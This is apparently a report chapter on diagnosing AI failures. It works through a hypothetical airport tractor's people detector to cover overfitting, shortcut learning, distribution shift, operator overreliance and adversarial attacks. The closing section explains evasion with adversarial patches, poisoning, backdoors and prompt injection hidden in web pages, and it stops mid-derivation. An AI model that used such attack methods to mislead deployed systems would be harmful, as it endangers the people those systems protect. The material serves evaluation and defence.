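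Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that such appeals to simplicity explain the success of large networks. The classical theorem concerns the capacity of a whole class of models, while the newer accounts rely on the simplicity of a single model, and that simplicity depends on the code used to describe the model. The researchers know of no theorem that firmly links this kind of simplicity to good predictions.

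Wilson's guarantee does cover single models, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. But it holds for any code chosen in advance, and most codes would give a useless limit. It does not explain why networks trained on real photographs should have short descriptions in the codes people use. On either view, an evaluator cannot predict a detector's performance on new images from its size and training score.

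### How benign is benign overfitting?

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still comes close to the best possible predictions as the data grow. Such a model has narrow spikes around the noisy examples and is right almost everywhere else. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that mathematicians can prove this happens in relatively simple models, such as linear regression, under explicit conditions on the data.

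Real networks seem to do less well. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, flipped some of the training labels for an image classifier that told animals from vehicles. The classifier made more test errors as more labels were flipped, and enlarging the training set did not eliminate these errors. The team calls this tempered overfitting, because the noise does lasting but limited harm. In catastrophic overfitting, the model does no better than random guessing.

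The length of training also mattered. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a network trained for one pass through the data was benign, while an identical one trained until it fitted every label was tempered. If a maker's labels contain errors, stopping early may therefore help the model miss fewer workers without changing its size.

The remaining harm may be concentrated around mislabelled training examples. According to *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), the largest networks confidently predict the wrong label for inputs near such examples. If an annotator once labelled a kneeling mechanic as cargo, the tractor's detector may be confidently wrong about people who look much like him and reliable about everyone else. These mistakes would barely raise its average error.

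Engineers also have reasons not to count on a second descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, perhaps because engineers use early stopping and similar methods. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network would need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet perfectly. Many image classifiers had fewer, so the old U-shaped curve still described them. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) cites earlier research finding that the peak in test error before the second descent grows as the share of wrong labels rises.

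Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are a different kind of exception. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that in most practical settings their training and test losses cannot both be small, and finds a U-shaped curve instead of a double descent. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) also finds that overfitting harms these models. The maker of a people detector might use a diffusion model to generate extra training images, and should then check that the new images aren't close copies of the existing ones.

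### Overfitting to a reused test set

Engineers can overfit to test data without training on it. Suppose the maker builds 100 versions of the detector, each of which would miss 6% of workers in the long run, and tests them all on the same 2,000 workers. If their errors were independent, the luckiest version would miss only about 4.7%. The maker would choose that version and report 4.7%, but it would still miss about 6% of workers in new images. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller.

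A test score can overstate a model's accuracy by more if engineers use each result to design the next version. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, cite a known result that, for problems with two possible answers, k such tests on n examples can inflate the score by an amount proportional to √(k/n) in the worst case. With 100 tests on 10,000 images, √(k/n) is 0.1, so the inflation could be on the order of ten percentage points. They proved that problems with more classes are harder to overfit in this way, a protection that a detector lacks if it only distinguishes "worker" from "no worker".

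The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that a test set should ideally stay locked in a vault until the analysis is over. Researchers had ignored this ideal for years with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To measure the effect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and new classifiers on them (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

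When the classifiers were tested on new images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But their ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. This is evidence against overfitting to the old test images, which should have made later models gain less on the new images than on the old ones.

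Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder to classify. When they kept only the easiest candidates for the new ImageNet set, accuracies almost returned to their original levels. Most of the drop therefore came from distribution shift, which the researchers had tried to avoid. The pattern does not rule out a distortion that affected every model equally. However, years of tuning do not easily explain why AlexNet, an early network, lost 12.5 points on ImageNet while the model that had led the original ranking lost 10.7.

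Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, shows competitors their scores on a public test set while they work and uses a separate set to decide the winner. Roelofs and colleagues studied over 100 of these competitions and similarly found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public set, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026).

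More recent evidence is less uniform. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches for the best training settings, which repeatedly compare scores on the same validation data. About 40% of the searches showed at least some overfitting to those data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) still treats the 2019 findings as good evidence that reuse was not the main problem with public benchmarks, and stresses that the rankings held up.

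The ImageNet models kept their ranking while losing more than ten percentage points of accuracy. A stable ranking is enough for choosing the best classifier, but an airport also needs to know how many workers the tractor will fail to detect.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* proposes a way to limit the possible damage, based on how briefly the final model can be described to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from results on this test set. The shorter the description, the less information from the test can have influenced the design. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* applies the idea to AI agents that do machine-learning research. The problem is more pressing with such agents because they can try far more versions than a human team. An evaluator should ask the maker how many versions it scored on the final test set and whether it kept any images unused.

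### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a clue that happens to accompany the right answer, so it can do well on fresh data from the same source and fail elsewhere. For example, if a system for detecting airport workers is trained on images from one airport where every worker wears a yellow vest, it may learn to look for yellow vests. It would then pass tests at that airport but miss workers at an airport where the vests are blue.

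DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined other researchers' reports that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In those studies, the X-rays of infected patients usually came from one source and those of uninfected people from another, so any feature that distinguished the sources also distinguished infected from uninfected people.

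DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks on 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

To find out why, the team changed individual details in the images. X-rays carry a marker that shows the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. Giving an image the style of marker common in the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image, which imitated a difference in how the patients were positioned, also raised the odds.

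This failure is better described as shortcut learning than as overfitting, if overfitting means a gap between accuracy on training data and on fresh data. The networks passed the fresh-data test, and simpler models, including a logistic regression, lost as much accuracy at the new hospitals. The criminal-recognition systems that Kroll and Berzins class as overfitting are also better described as shortcut learning.

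A test at another site may not expose the shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues found that some irrelevant clues, such as patient positioning, carried over to the Spanish images, so part of the remaining performance may also have come from shortcuts. Testing the tractor at a second airport where everyone also wears yellow would not help, so the maker would have to photograph people without vests.

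### Underspecification

A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on fresh data but behave differently under other conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with 50 copies of an image classifier, trained on the same data with the same settings. Only random choices, such as the initial values of the parameters, differed.

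The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on damaged ones, as did its accuracy on a different kind of damage.

The team found the same problem in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten versions of the model performed similarly on images from familiar cameras but varied more on images from a camera type absent from training. The test on the new camera used only 287 images, but the difference in variation was larger than chance would easily explain. The evidence was weaker for a skin-disease model. Its accuracy on one skin type varied noticeably between versions, but the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

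Underspecification differs from a shortcut that a model must take to get the best test score. D'Amour and colleagues describe such a shortcut in a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carried some of the doctors' knowledge, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on the test. When a process is underspecified, a safer model with an equally good score exists, but luck may determine whether the developer gets it.

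The maker is more likely to get a reliable detector if it trains several and tests each in rain, in snow and on people in unfamiliar clothing. Novak (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications*, a report for defence buyers, mentions this approach but calls it expensive. Novak also warns that there may be no single model that passes every test.

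### Distribution shift as a rival explanation

Novak distinguishes three kinds of shift. The inputs can change, as when workers put on winter hoods. The mix of answers can change, for example if twice as many people walk across the apron. The relation between inputs and answers can also change. If ramp workers start hanging spare vests on parked carts, a vest no longer means that somebody is wearing it. Novak adds that shift often appears as a gradual decline. This helps distinguish it from overfitting, which is present from the first day. However, a tractor that moves to a new airport may meet a shift all at once.

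The table shows what an evaluator would expect from each explanation if it acted alone.

| Explanation | Fresh data from the same source | Conditions of use | Training repeated on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Clearly worse than in training | About as bad as on fresh data | Many mistakes on ordinary images change |
| Shortcut learning | Good | Bad where the clue is missing or misleading | Usually the same kind of mistake |
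| Underspecification | Good | Good or bad, depending on the copy | Results in unusual conditions change |
| Shift that the data did not prepare the model for | Good | Bad | Similarly bad |

Shift, shortcuts and underspecification often occur together in practice. Blue vests at the new airport are a shift, and the detector's reliance on yellow is the shortcut that makes the shift dangerous. If some retrained copies rely on yellow and others on body shape, the training process is also underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences between copies of language models, so a shortcut that disappears after retraining may still have caused the original failure.

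### The Air Force targeting model

An Air Force experiment shows how hard it is to separate these explanations after a failure. Major General Daniel Simpson described it in 2021, in remarks reported by Defense One in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. A target-recognition program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90% confident in its answers. He attributed the failure to training on the wrong data.

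Distribution shift is the best-supported explanation, because the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed. But they changed together, so the result does not show which of them mattered. The engineers could have tested the other combinations, such as the old sensor from above or the new sensor with one missile.

Simpson probably used "wrong training data" to mean data that did not cover the new conditions. Nothing in his account suggests wrong labels, so an evaluator should not record this as corrupted data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot quoted in the article, attributes such brittleness to training data with too many images of one type or from one viewpoint and too few of others.

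Overfitting may have contributed to the program's fall in accuracy, but the article does not give enough detail to establish this. It reports that the program performed well under perfect conditions, but not whether the test images were new or had been used in training. If the program was right 95% of the time on new images from the first sensor, overfitting explains little of the fall to 25%. If it was never tested on such images, its generalization gap is unknown.

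The program may also have learned a shortcut, recognising something about the setting rather than the missile. The engineers could have detected underspecification only by training several copies of the program. Both figures come from a general's spoken summary of one test of unknown size. They are good evidence that the program failed and that its confidence was worthless, but poor evidence of why it failed.

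### Signs in operation

An overfitted detector makes mistakes on new cases even when they are ordinary. For example, it misses a worker standing in daylight, in normal clothing, at the airport where the maker took its training images. Testing it requires new cases because it may do perfectly on scenes that resemble those images. If the misses are concentrated in snow or among people in blue vests, distribution shift or a shortcut is a more likely cause than overfitting.

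High confidence in wrong answers is another sign of overfitting. Once a detector has fitted nearly all its training labels, its scores on the training images tend to be close to 0% or 100%, and its scores can stay extreme on images where it is much less reliable. The evaluator can check for this by collecting all the fresh images that the detector gave around a 90% chance of showing a worker and counting how many do. If only 70% do, the scores are too high. Overconfidence does not identify overfitting by itself, since the Air Force program had a much larger gap between confidence and accuracy, probably because of shift.

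A third sign is that results change when engineers repeat the training. A model that has learned accidental patterns in its training sample may learn different ones when trained on other images or from another random start. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) found that label noise increases this variation, so unstable results can also be a sign of bad labels.

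Some instability is normal. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, two copies of the classifier gave different answers on an average of 16% of ordinary test images, although their overall accuracy was almost identical. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual settings and viewpoints, they differed on 51%. As with corrected labels, a single retrained detector is therefore weak evidence about an accident. The evaluator should compare several copies trained in the original way with several whose training stopped earlier.

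Adding data can help distinguish overfitting from shift. If the maker doubles the number of images from its own airport and the miss rate on fresh images there falls from 6% to 4%, the detector had probably been overfitting. If the miss rate at the customer's airport falls only from 9% to 8.5%, most of the remaining problem comes from differences between the two airports, and the next images should come from the customer's.

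## Operator overreliance

An operator overrelies on a system when she accepts its output, or fails to check it, more than the system's reliability warrants. The safety operator on the baggage tractor overrelies on it if she fills in paperwork during the ride because the tractor has always braked before.

An operator can accept a wrong output without relying too much on the system. Suppose she sits in a control room and sees only the camera image. The detector is right about 99 images in 100, and she is right about 90. Unless she can tell which of its answers are wrong, she will make the fewest mistakes by accepting all of them. On the tractor itself, she can look through the windscreen with almost no effort, so the detector's good record doesn't justify failing to look. An evaluator therefore has to find out what the operator could have seen and how much effort a check would have taken.

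### Complacency, automation bias and disuse

Researchers who study how people work with machines call overreliance "misuse" and its opposite "disuse", terms that come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Disuse means ignoring or switching off a system that deserves more trust. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause disuse. If a tractor's automatic brake stops it for shadows ten times a shift, the operator may switch the brake off and lose its protection against real collisions.

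Complacency is a failure to monitor, as when the operator looks at her paperwork instead of the apron. Automation bias means letting the system's output replace her own judgement. It can lead to an error of commission, such as releasing the brake because the screen reports a clear path, although she can see a worker's boots behind the cart. If she overlooks the worker because the detector did not report him, she makes an error of omission. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias by the way people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks tends to neglect the one that the system seems to be handling.

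The same defect can lead to misuse or disuse. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical airport where software recommends the order in which aircraft should land. Controllers who can't understand the recommendations in time may start to ignore them (disuse) or may follow them without understanding them (misuse).

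### Why operators stop checking

Rare errors make monitoring feel pointless. Suppose an automated tractor encounters 20 workers a day and fails to brake for one in 1,000. Its operator will see a failure about once every 50 working days, and on the other 49 her watching changes nothing. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, quotes an American general's description of the same problem in missile crews: "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant for long periods when nothing unusual happens.

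In an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that the system's advice influenced participants' final judgements more when they were short of time. More experienced participants relied on it less, but this could also lead them to reject good advice. Users are also more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

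Sometimes the display omits what the operator needs to know. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the control room at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a partial meltdown in 1979. No instrument directly showed the level of cooling water, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The tractor's screen could mislead in a similar way if it shows only a box around each detected worker, because it would look the same when the apron is empty and when mud covers the lens.

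Operators can also lose the skills they need to intervene. Hawley writes that people who rarely control a system by hand are slower to notice a problem and to take over. He also rejects the common belief that automation reduces the need for training, because an operator has to understand a complicated system well to know when to overrule it.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers can measure overreliance by comparing people's decisions without advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. For example, an airport could show operators recorded scenes and have them decide whether to stop a tractor.

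| Detector's report | Operators' correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Correct | 95% |
| Wrong | 40% |

A correct report adds 15 percentage points and a wrong one takes away 40. If the detector is right in a share a of the scenes, the operators' accuracy in per cent is

95a + 40(1 − a)

Operators make correct decisions in 80% of scenes on their own and in 89.5% with a detector that is right 90% of the time. Removing the detector would therefore be a mistake, but even with its advice, operators are right slightly less often than the detector they are supposed to check. The advice starts to do more harm than good when the detector's accuracy falls below about 73%.

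The scenes must be equally difficult in all three conditions. A detector's real mistakes often happen in the dark or in rain, when people also see badly. If operators without advice are right in only 50% of those scenes, the wrong reports lower accuracy by ten percentage points, not 40. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing people who judge the same scenes with different reports, some of them deliberately wrong. However, these planted errors may be more frequent or easier to spot than real ones.

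The same comparison can reveal disuse. If correct reports raised accuracy only from 80% to 82%, the operators would be ignoring most of the help available. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measured both problems with two versions of a medical AI system. Doctors trusted 23.9% of the wrong answers from one version and 27.4% from the other, but distrusted 4.6% of the first version's correct answers and 52.9% of the second's. An answer counted as trusted only if a doctor ranked it first, so some "distrusted" answers may have been ranked second.

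### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
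|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group followed wrong suggestions so often that they misread more than half of those images. But the radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the drop in accuracy reflects both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the system was simulated and that the figures do not carry over directly to practice. A real system would probably make fewer than 12 errors in 40 images, which would give radiologists less reason to be suspicious.

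Earlier research gives clearer evidence that advice can cause the mistake. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which incorrect prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found without it. It also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who used advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

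*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than having no advice. It also says that correct advice increased the probability of a correct decision tenfold. A tenfold increase would be possible only if people were right at most 10% of the time without advice, so the figure probably refers to odds.

More recent trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. They had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half saw the original recommendations and scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning. The others, who saw recommendations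 with deliberate errors in three of the cases, averaged 73.3%.

After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each of the other cases. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show whether the doctors with bad advice did worse than they would have done alone.

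Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw the model's usual accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a score based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers had planted the errors in the recommendations. The traffic light may work less well on a model's own mistakes, because the other models might make the same ones.

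Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance, as long as checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. It also cites evidence that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide before seeing its answer. The tractor's operator has no time to decide first in traffic, but a reviewer of recorded images could.

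A system can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. On their own, they chose correctly in 62% of cases, and inaccurate predictions lowered their accuracy significantly. Withholding the inaccurate predictions helped overall, but clinicians then left more of the patients who needed treatment untreated. The lack of a prediction may have reassured them. This increase appeared only among clinicians without AI experience.

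Not every study finds overreliance. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors with and without access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 participants, and the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access apparently gained little from the model's good answers, which suggests disuse.

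*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks, which makes evidence from real clinics valuable. In one trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tested whether they could tell from a doctor's notes if the consultation had involved the chatbot. Their accuracy was not distinguishable from chance. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but weaker evidence against overreliance, because the overall pattern would barely change if the chatbot misled a doctor only occasionally.

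The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An evaluator therefore can't apply a figure from radiology to the tractor.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can track and fire at targets with little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Patriot identified targets by programmed criteria rather than with a trained model, but its crews, like the tractor's operator, were responsible for catching the system's mistakes.

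On the night of the first accident, 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, received no reply, and fired.

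The British board of inquiry noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had followed its rules of engagement, and the board listed eight contributory factors. The classification criteria covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of the airspace around it.

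A second American review, by the Defense Science Board (2005), found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the system misidentified just one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms for every nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. In a heavy missile attack, a larger share of the same software's alarms would be real, so operators could trust them much more.

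After the Tornado accident, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed when electromagnetic interference caused a battery to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to be made ready. He apparently only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile found no target at the expected location and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

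Overreliance explains the Tornado accident better than the loss of the F/A-18. The crew that fired on the Tornado accepted a wrong classification, as their training had encouraged them to do. In the F/A-18 case, the director gave the standby order in an attempt to check the system, but he either did not know or forgot what it would do. His mistake is closer to a failure mode that Nagy and Miller list, in which operators misunderstand the system.

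After the second accident, the Air Force no longer let Patriot units fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get it. The military had trusted Patriot too much, and now its restrictions made the system nearly unusable against ballistic missiles, its main target.

### Does human oversight make a function less critical?

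Nagy and Miller propose letting a person monitor and override a machine-learning function to avoid a code check that is impractical for trained models. They define autonomy as operating without human intervention, so this oversight makes the function less autonomous. Its criticality rating then falls, which removes the need for the code check.

The argument shows how to get a lower rating, but it supports a claim about safety only if we also assume that the person will catch the errors. In Nagy and Miller's example of package-delivery robots, the user can take manual control, cancel a delivery, check the recipient by sight or abort the operation, but having these options does not guarantee that the user will act in time.

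Nagy and Miller partly recognise the problem. They write that final approval is meaningless unless users know enough to judge how well the algorithm is performing, and they admit that a human check on identification may not be feasible in other systems. They also include overreliance among the five causes to investigate in this example. The military standard puts procedures and training last in its order of preference for countermeasures.

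The remaining risk is easy to calculate. If the tractor fails to brake in a share m of encounters and the operator catches a share c of those failures, the share that gets past both is

m(1 − c)

With one braking failure in 1,000 encounters, there are 100 failures in 100,000.

| Share of failures the operator catches | Uncaught failures in 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 90% | 10 |

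If the operator catches 50% of failures instead of 90%, workers face five times the risk, even though the tractor has a person on board in both cases. She would have to catch 99.9% to reduce uncaught failures to one in a million encounters.

An operator can catch a smaller share of a detector's failures as the detector improves. Suppose the old version failed 100 times in 100,000 encounters and the operator caught 90% of those failures. The new version fails only 20 times in 100,000, so she sees a failure about once every 250 working days. If she now catches only half of them, ten failures still get past her, the same number as before.

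The operator and the detector may also struggle in the same conditions. If 40 of the detector's 100 failures happen on rainy nights, and the operator catches half of those and 95% of the others, she misses 23. Her overall catch rate is 77%, although a daytime test would have suggested 95%.

The lower rating can itself increase the risk if it leads to less testing. Suppose a less thorough evaluation lets a detector with twice as many failures into service, 200 in 100,000 encounters instead of 100. If an operator catches half of them, 100 still go uncaught, so the workers are no safer than they would be with the more carefully tested detector and no operator on board.

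An operator also needs enough time to act. Suppose the tractor travels at 15 km/h, normally starts braking eight metres from a worker and needs three metres to stop. The operator can't know that it has failed to brake until it passes the eight-metre point. She then has five metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to notice and press the button.

In AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, describes how police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but also had 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich thinks a police force could handle false alarms safely with careful human checks. He thinks an officer wearing a body camera and facing someone who may be armed could not handle them safely, so he opposes using the technology in that situation.

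The evidence does not justify assuming that operators catch a high share of errors. In Dratsch's study, the most experienced radiologists were right in fewer than half the cases where the advice was wrong, though their task was quite different from the tractor operator's. Two of 11 engagements by American Patriot units hit friendly aircraft, but this 18% is not the share of errors that crews missed, which can't be calculated without knowing how many false targets they correctly rejected.

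The airport could measure the tractor operators' catch rate by staging failures with a dummy and a disabled detector. The operators would have to catch all 29 of 29 independent failures to support a claim of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Frequent tests could also keep them alert, because they would see failures more often. If the lower rating depends on human oversight, the evaluator should require such a test before granting it.

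### The moral crumple zone

Some critics object that "overreliance" blames people for behaviour that the system's designers and managers encouraged. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest person absorbs the blame, even though she may have had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the safety driver who faced possible criminal charges after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

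Early news reports on the Three Mile Island accident emphasised human error. Elish points out that the operators' instruments had given them incorrect information, and that managers had saved time and money by cutting corners in valve tests. The managers had also left a troublesome pipe in service for weeks. The presidential commission described these problems but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

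Patriot crews were in a similar position. In an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traced the shootdowns to decisions made years before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warned against blaming operators too heavily when they had largely done what they had learned to do. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, which Hawley considered unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias.

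The objection is strong on the question of whom to punish, but weaker as an argument against listing the operator's behavior among the causes. Elish herself accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident and made it worse. An operator can contribute to an accident without being to blame, and leaving the operator's behavior out of the report would also hide the conditions that led to that behavior.

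CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* looks for those conditions at three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation. The evaluator could test how much depended on one user by staging the same failure for 20 other operators with the same training, screen and paperwork. If 16 of them also miss the dummy, a different operator would probably have made little difference, and the airport should change the working conditions. If only two miss it, her own conduct was more likely a separate cause.

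### Signs in operation

An operator who overrelies on a system accepts its wrong answers nearly as often as its correct ones. An evaluator can detect this from a high acceptance rate before checking individual decisions. If a system is wrong in ten cases out of 100 and a reviewer accepts 99 of its answers, she must have accepted at least nine of the ten wrong ones. If the system is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, the evaluator can infer very little from the same acceptance rate.

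Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, such as decisions that take one second when a proper check takes ten, or overrides that become rarer over the months while the error rate stays the same. The tractor's operator normally does nothing, so the evaluator needs a record of where she was looking and what the screen displayed.

Unlike overreliance, disuse shows up as operators silencing alarms, switching off the automatic brake or overruling correct reports. If an operator ignores a correct warning after 50 false ones and an accident follows, the detector's threshold is more likely to be at fault than the operator, though an evaluator may conclude that she was careless.

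## Adversarial deception of a deployed model

Adversarial deception occurs when an opponent manipulates what a deployed model senses to make the model give a wrong output. For example, an intruder might tape a printed pattern to a baggage cart so that the tractor's people detector fails to detect a worker beside the cart.

The definition has three conditions. Somebody must want the model to be wrong, that person must arrange the input to mislead it, and the arrangement must cause the wrong output. If the pattern is on the cart but the detector missed the worker because of mud on the lens, the third condition fails, because the detector would have missed him without the pattern too.

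Deception leaves the software and the parameters as the maker delivered them. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, so the model is already faulty when the tractor leaves the factory. In an intrusion, the attacker breaks into the tractor's computer and changes a file or deletes the detector's reports. Rain and bad light can also cause a miss, but they are not deception because no opponent arranged them.

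*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a standard vocabulary for such attacks. It classifies them by the stage at which they occur, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. Poisoning is an attack during training. Evasion changes the input of a deployed model to get a wrong prediction, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. Evasion violates the model's integrity, while other attacks aim to make the model unavailable or to extract private information. A backdoor attack requires access to both the training data and the deployed model's input. The taxonomy does not cover ordinary break-ins, which fall under conventional computer security.

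An attacker can also deceive a language model by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else.

### Why small changes can matter

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a model that only adds up weighted inputs. Suppose an image consists of n brightness values x, each with a weight w, and the model reports a worker if the score s is above zero:

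s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker who knows the weights can lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. Each change then pushes the score down. If each value moves by ε and the average size of a weight is m, the score falls by

ε × m × n

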